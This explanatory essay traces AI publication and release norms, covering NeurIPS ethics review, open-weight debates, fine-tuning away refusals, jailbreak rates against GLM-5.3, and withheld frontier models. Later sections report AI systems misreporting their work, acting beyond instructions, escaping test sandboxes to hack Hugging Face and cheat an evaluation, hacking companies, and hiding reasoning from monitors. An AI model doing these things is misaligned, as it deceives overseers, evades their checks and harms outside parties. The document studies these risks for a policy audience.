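NeurIPS had more power than the Partnership on AI, because researchers' careers depended on getting papers accepted there. In 2020 it required every submission to include a statement on the work's broader impact, good and bad, and let reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The advisers saw about one in 730 of that year's 9,467 submissions.

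Prunkl and colleagues identified a problem with the timing of impact statements. Authors write them after finishing the research, whereas a university board reviews research on human subjects before it begins. The NSABB had also received the bird flu papers only after the research was finished.

Compliance was high but often shallow. Ashurst and colleagues found that 10% of the accepted papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Statements averaged 169 words, and authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms. Unsurprisingly so, since an author who described a serious danger might attract an ethics review and gained nothing by it. The official guidance was also sparse, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact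 Statements* (2021), and authors were unsure how anyone would assess what they wrote. Ashurst and colleagues add that some authors investigated the ethical issues thoroughly, and that one year was too short to judge the idea's potential.

In 2021, after only one year, the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility.

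Ethics review continued and grew. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 502 papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions. In the main track, the most common reason was bias and discrimination, with 122 papers, followed by privacy and security, with 91. Only 76 papers raised concerns about inappropriate applications and impact, the category closest to misuse. Of 419 flagged papers checked in 2022, 103 had no apparent ethical issue, according to NeurIPS (2022).

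Both measures still exist in 2026 in a mild form. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) makes the checklist compulsory but does not require a section on broader impacts. It says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and that the conference can reject work that violates its code of ethics. The checklist, reproduced in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), warns that the organisers will reject a paper without one, but says that answering "No" to a question is generally no reason for rejection. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models patents and search trends, reasonably answers that the checklist's question about safeguards for releasing risky models or data does not apply.

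Ethics reviewers only advise. NeurIPS (2026) told volunteers in May that the main programme committee decides, and that it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. Rejecting a paper might not keep much secret, since NeurIPS lets authors post preprints before review. Submissions have also more than doubled, to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so each paper competes with many more for reviewers' attention.

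### Authors who decided for themselves

With no body to consult, researchers who wrote hazardous papers mostly made up their own rules. The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used machine learning to design medicines. Its software normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on threats from new technology, the company's scientists set the software to look for toxic molecules instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known nerve agents and many compounds new to the researchers.

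Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They had not made any of the molecules, and predicting toxicity is much less than manufacturing a usable weapon. They described their work in general terms but did not publish the list of molecules. They also proposed that companies let outsiders use such models through a controlled online service, and that researchers have a hotline for reporting suspected misuse.

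Redacting the data still revealed the idea, a separate hazard in Bostrom's 2011 classification. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". They evidently thought that chemists and regulators needed the warning more than attackers needed the hint. This is plausible, because many people in drug discovery had never considered the risk and a capable attacker might well have already thought of it, but they were judging their own paper. NeurIPS now lists the paper as further reading on dual use.

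Before publishing *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the researchers consulted several offices at their university and told Canadian government bodies about the threat. Those conversations influenced what they published and who could access the rest. Such care seems uncommon. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Thirty-one acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only eight reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or notifying the maker of a vulnerable product.

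### From the research community to the companies

While conferences were experimenting with impact statements, the largest models were becoming products. OpenAI created a commercial arm in March 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft that July. In 2020 it published a paper detailing the size, design and training data of its next model, GPT-3, but did not release the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's replies, so the company could charge for use and cut off anyone who misused the model. Ashurst and colleagues found that the GPT-3 paper had the longest impact statement at NeurIPS that year, at 4,337 words, but the conference had no say in who could use the model.

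OpenAI treated withholding GPT-2's weights as a temporary measure that it had to justify, and it explained its reasoning to other researchers every few months. But it had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-3's weights permanently, because publishing them would have let competitors sell the same service.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that gave test results and discussed the model's risks at length. The report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, and how OpenAI had assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said the company had been wrong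 to share its research so openly.

Crootof had warned in 2019 that companies could use safety as a pretext for secrecy. She thought they could still be open about what a system could do and why they were withholding the rest, so that others could criticise weak excuses. OpenAI partly met that standard in the GPT-4 report, but it cited both safety and competition for the whole list of omissions, so readers could not tell which details it considered dangerous and which it merely wanted to keep from Google. Two students had tested OpenAI's caution in 2019 by rebuilding GPT-2 for $50,000, but GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

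## The dispute over releasing model weights

Few groups could afford to train a rival to GPT-4, but that cost limits who can have such a model only while its weights stay private. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. These usually aren't fully open source, a term that Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for releases that include the training data and code.

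### What a downloaded copy allows

When customers use a model through a company's servers, the company can screen their requests, watch for patterns of abuse, ban a customer, strengthen a safeguard that somebody has got around, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines. The developer may release a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

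Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Every downloaded copy includes this training because it is part of the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently defeat earlier tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

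Legitimate users benefit from the same independence. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A business can adapt the model to its needs without the risk that a supplier will change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, also requires the weights.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta first tried to share its model weights only with researchers. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and invited academics, government bodies and other research groups to apply for access. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer was running a version on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 fine-tuning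 the smallest model to follow instructions.

Managed access is hard to maintain for a file that many people want. If each approved recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 recipients does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, although a leaker may not have thought about the risks at all.

Two American senators wrote to Meta that June to criticise its precautions. In July the company released Llama 2 for anyone to download and most businesses to use commercially. The leak had shown how much outsiders would build on Meta's models, and no visible disaster had followed to make an open release look reckless, though the leak did not force Meta's decision.

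### Arguments for and against release

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became the best-known defender of open weights. In a 2024 essay he argued that open models would be safer because many people could examine them, and that wide access would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. He also said that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it would lose much less than OpenAI by giving them away.

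Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the maker of the Firefox browser, describes people whom commercial suppliers have little reason to serve. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers diagnose cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. But hardly anyone wants to withhold models like these, so these examples don't help much in deciding whether to publish the most capable ones.

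Outside scrutiny is a better reason to publish a large model's weights. Researchers who have the weights can look for hidden flaws without asking a company that might dislike what they find. These flaws are harder to repair than those in open-source software, because nobody can reliably read and correct billions of weights the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code. Even after a repair, an attacker can keep using the faulty version.

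Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who opposes release, has compared publishing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. The comparison is too strong for any model published so far, but opponents can make a good case just from the fact that a release can't be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights and then learns the model is more dangerous than it thought can only warn people, while it could add safeguards the next day if the model ran only on its own servers.

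### Marginal risk

Criminals already have search engines, textbooks and older models, so a new model adds to the danger only if it lets them do more harm than they already could. This added danger is called the model's marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing research had mostly failed to measure it. For example, showing that a model gives dangerous advice proves little if the same advice is easy to find online.

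Marginal risk depends on how many people try something as well as how often they succeed. Suppose 100 groups attempt a certain attack each year and 2% succeed with existing tools, so two attacks succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 3% and makes the attack cheap enough that 50 more groups try it. An average of 4.5 attacks then succeed each year, so the marginal risk is 2.5 successful attacks a year. Researchers whose experiment measured only the success rate would have predicted one extra successful attack. A full calculation would also subtract the attacks that defenders prevented by using the model.

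In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, used this test in a report that President Biden had requested. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. Publishing weights stayed legal while officials monitored the practice. The short-lived export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights, and that July the Trump administration encouraged companies to release them in its AI plan.

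The test can fail if each developer compares its model only with the latest one available. If five successive releases each raise attackers' success rate by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 61%. OpenAI's comparison of one GPT-2 version with the next had the same weakness.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong model that reasons through problems before answering. Sam Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2.

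Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make its larger version as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version to use a web browser and answer biology questions, including finding errors they had planted in laboratory protocols, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

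The biology version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. The hacking version also did worse than o3. OpenAI had already classed o3 as below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the fine-tuned model below that level too. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

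Developers had usually tested how often the released version of an open model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. Wallace and colleagues tested the model that such an attacker would have. They may have overstated the marginal risk, because they did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way. Their comparison with o3 is less useful, because the public could not get the version without refusals that they used, whereas anyone could download gpt-oss. OpenAI also judged for itself how much extra risk was acceptable, and no outside body could overrule it.

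### A trial with novices

A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help at a laboratory bench. Critics of the NSABB, the American biosecurity board, had made a similar argument about the methods sections of the bird flu papers. Hong and colleagues tested the idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with access to AI models or with the internet alone. Both groups carried out laboratory tasks that together imitated the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

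In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that gap was not quite statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weaker evidence that they did not help at all. Only about nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also could not show what trained biologists might do with the same models, or whether AI would lead more people to attempt such work.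 By late 2026, the models it tested were more than a year out of date.

### Filtering the training data

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead keep the model from learning the hazardous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving the text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

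O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, filtered much more thoroughly. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents, then used a simple program to search the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they deleted every match, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a more selective version, they used a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, to identify the harmless matches and keep them in the data. That extra check took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

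They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. One question is about the mutations that appeared when H5N1 spread through the air in a mammal, the kind of detail the NSABB had wanted *Science* and *Nature* to leave out in 2011. The filtered models did much worse on this test than the unfiltered one but equally well on unrelated subjects.

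O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The best safeguards added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so an attacker with more text and computing power might get further.

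The main limit of filtering is that filtered models could still use the missing hazardous facts when the researchers supplied them in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

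Filtering therefore suits knowledge that is rare and easy to recognise, such as how to enhance a particular virus. It works poorly against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing and repairing programs, and few developers would sell a model that could not program.

### Chinese models and the lag behind the frontier

By 2026 the strongest open models came from several competing Chinese companies, so an American developer that withheld its weights could at most delay the appearance of similar ones. Arguments over whether to publish powerful weights are therefore based on the doubtful assumption that somebody can decide for everyone.

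Several groups have measured that delay. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) published in June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older. On the networks, it matched closed models that were seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. For AI in general, Mozilla puts the lag at about four months, and a Hugging Face report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* puts it at two to five.

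Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one long attempt to attack a simulated network at $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was less capable. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of their chances against a well-protected company.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held the weights back for two weeks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Even the shortest deadline Project Zero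 plans to give vendors for fixing a single flaw is longer than two weeks. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these protect only copies whose operators choose to use them.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Five months after announcing the model, it published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results. Asked to build a complete exploit for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source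 programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200.

The differences between the results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance, so the two models may be about equally good at these tasks. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it competes with Z.ai and they support its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But the American government's centre had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues say the limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Finding flaws was faster than fixing them, as the patching figures from November show, and many were still unfixed when attackers got a comparable model.

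Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, was less worried. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, he observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Asking for such evidence is fair, but a month is a short time, and investigators may struggle to identify a model that attackers run on their own machines.

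According to AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. Joshua Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, where he urges governments and companies to spend less effort on denying attackers access to the best models and more on getting defenders to adopt them, even if some attackers benefit too. This makes sense for models that are already public, since nobody can withdraw them. For a model that is still private, even a four-month delay is worth having if defenders use the time to install fixes.

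### Release policies in late 2026

Meta has gone back to publishing weights. In Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. That day in August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. In October it published Muse Spark Open. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) called it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. Lambert wrote that without that release and one from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

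OpenAI publishes some weights but keeps its most capable models on its own servers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at building exploits. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model for almost any purpose. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 with a public warning about open models whose hacking skills approach the best available. Moonshot, another Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model in July, about two weeks before the date it had set for publishing the weights.

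The American government has mostly left these decisions to the developers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban as of October, only narrower measures such as limits on what public bodies may buy. In August the White House gave companies a plan for testing new models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the reviews would be voluntary and exclude open models. China's state news agency Xinhua, drawing on American media in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), reported that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would need testing.

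The exemption spares American open developers a burden that their Chinese rivals would not share, and their models were well behind the frontier when officials drafted the plan. But it means the government tests only models that a company can still withdraw, and nobody can withdraw an open model once its weights are published. Xinhua adds that officials might review open models later if their abilities improved sharply. That review would be of little use unless it happened before the developer published the weights.

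## Withheld models and redacted evidence at frontier AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they can withdraw a model even after customers have started using it. In 2026 each company also kept a new model from ordinary customers because it judged release too risky. Both keep most of their training methods secret, as OpenAI has since its GPT-4 report. Anthropic also removed evidence from an outside study of how much AI is speeding up its research.

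### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Its skill at programming also made it unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it later helped find weaknesses in cryptography. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed with the company's reasoning that such abilities would soon spread and that the software industry needed time to prepare.

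Anthropic described the model's abilities and test results in a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card without offering the model commercially. Readers could learn in detail why Anthropic thought the model was dangerous, but most could not test it.

Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners listed in *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for participants and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It charged $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model generated. Anthropic chose the participants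 itself, much as OpenAI had chosen its partners for GPT-2.

By June, the first 50 or so partners had made more than 10,000 findings, as Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. By early September, Anthropic's public ledger of its disclosures listed 2,736 findings, and maintainers had fixed only 202 of them, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger may omit fixes that partners made to their own products.

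Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's general abilities from the public for only two months. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the first model of that class available to everyone. Safeguards stopped ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. In November Anthropic released another restricted model, Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from isolated test environments (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

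This is managed access, and it was much easier to set up than the system the American biosecurity board wanted for the bird flu papers. Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls or rents, so it did not have to wait for agreement on an international body. But the arrangement binds only Anthropic, and no outsider can make the company admit an applicant or keep the restrictions.

### OpenAI's halted release

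OpenAI had a different reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the model, which it had planned to introduce in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). These faults mattered more because the model was also better at completing long tasks without help.

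A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the September decision a delay, whereas Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would instead work on the safety of later, more capable models.

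With GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, the developers mainly feared misuse, whereas with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI worried about what the model would do to its users. OpenAI's commercial interests therefore partly aligned with safety, since a model that misreports its own work is a poor product. Anthropic's decision in April is better evidence that a company will hold back a model customers want to buy, although warning that a model is too powerful to sell is also good advertising.

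Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but did not want to depend on it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had made the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

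### Staff who doubt that release will be possible

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

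Mills's sources blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. A more capable model also gets better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for whoever was checking.

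The companies did not deny the problem. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

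Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. But some of the same concerns are on the record. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI had halted a release. The sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which outsiders have no good way to test.

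One option under discussion was for companies to use their strongest models only internally and sell products made with them. That would prevent customers from misusing the models, but it would also give a few companies sole use of the most capable systems.

### The risks of keeping models internal

*When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) warned that AI development inside companies, often in private, was a serious threat to society. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. Claude models also hacked three companies during Anthropic's own testing. The public could not use the models involved, but that did not protect the companies they hacked.

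Internal models may have fewer protections than public ones. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the Hugging Face test, and that Anthropic's models had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argued that internal models had often undergone little safety testing, and that published evaluations might not reflect how companies used the models.

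Testers have a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards. If a model refuses to attempt a task, the test gives a misleading picture of what an attacker could do with it, which is why OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss before testing it. But the test environment then has to contain the model, and in these cases it did not.

Secrecy also leaves outsiders with outdated information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discussed an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic had described in August. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggested several good reasons for withholding it, including that it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors advance. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July,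 so readers learned about the model at least a month late. If such a model was already helping to build its successor, that delay matters more than it would for an ordinary product.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR, a California non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure that effect at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, internal analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

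Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which would imply that without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate.

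The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the later rise look steeper than it was. In informal polls, Anthropic staff also said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

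The rest of the evidence is mostly hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes terms under which Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose the removals and whether a finding depended heavily on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. These included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether progress will keep accelerating.

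Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It also reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

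The NSABB's plan for the bird flu papers would have hidden the methods from most readers, who could still have trusted the result because journal referees had seen everything. METR did something like the referees' job here, but no referees checked METR's work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published in September, had described the standard that this assessment could not meet. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued that readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their scientific judgment. Published evidence lets outside scientists reach their own conclusions and lets rival companies copy good safety practices. It also exposes an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly with the company.

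### Judging a conclusion without the evidence

A reader can still treat METR's conclusion as testimony and weigh it by how reliable they think METR is. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the doubling is real, and believes METR would be four times as likely to report a doubling if it were real as if it were not. METR's report should then raise the reader's confidence to 80%. If the reader trusts METR less, and thinks such a report is only twice as likely when the doubling is real, confidence should rise to 67%. With the full evidence, the reader could judge Anthropic directly instead of relying on an estimate of METR's reliability.

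METR's record supports a fairly high figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the published argument did not adequately support that conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An evaluator that wanted mainly to please the company would probably have left out these criticisms.

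METR had also been able to compare redacted and unredacted versions of a report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A similar comparison in 2026 showed how much a public summary can leave out. That August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was probably too high, though it considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2.

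That line mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for accelerating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A redaction that hides how close a company is to its own safety limit is much harder to defend than one that hides a trade secret, which may do the public little harm. The main protection against such redactions is METR's right to describe important ones.

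Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment at all. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. As far as anyone knows, METR has not passed the data it saw to a competitor, so Anthropic could also show that data to a second evaluator, such as a government institute or scientists who doubt METR's conclusion. Another opinion would be useful because METR's own team was not unanimous, even with full access.

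### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Methods for speeding up AI research fit both descriptions. A company would keep them from its rivals whether it sincerely feared a race or only wanted to win, so the METR redactions reveal almost nothing about Anthropic's motive.

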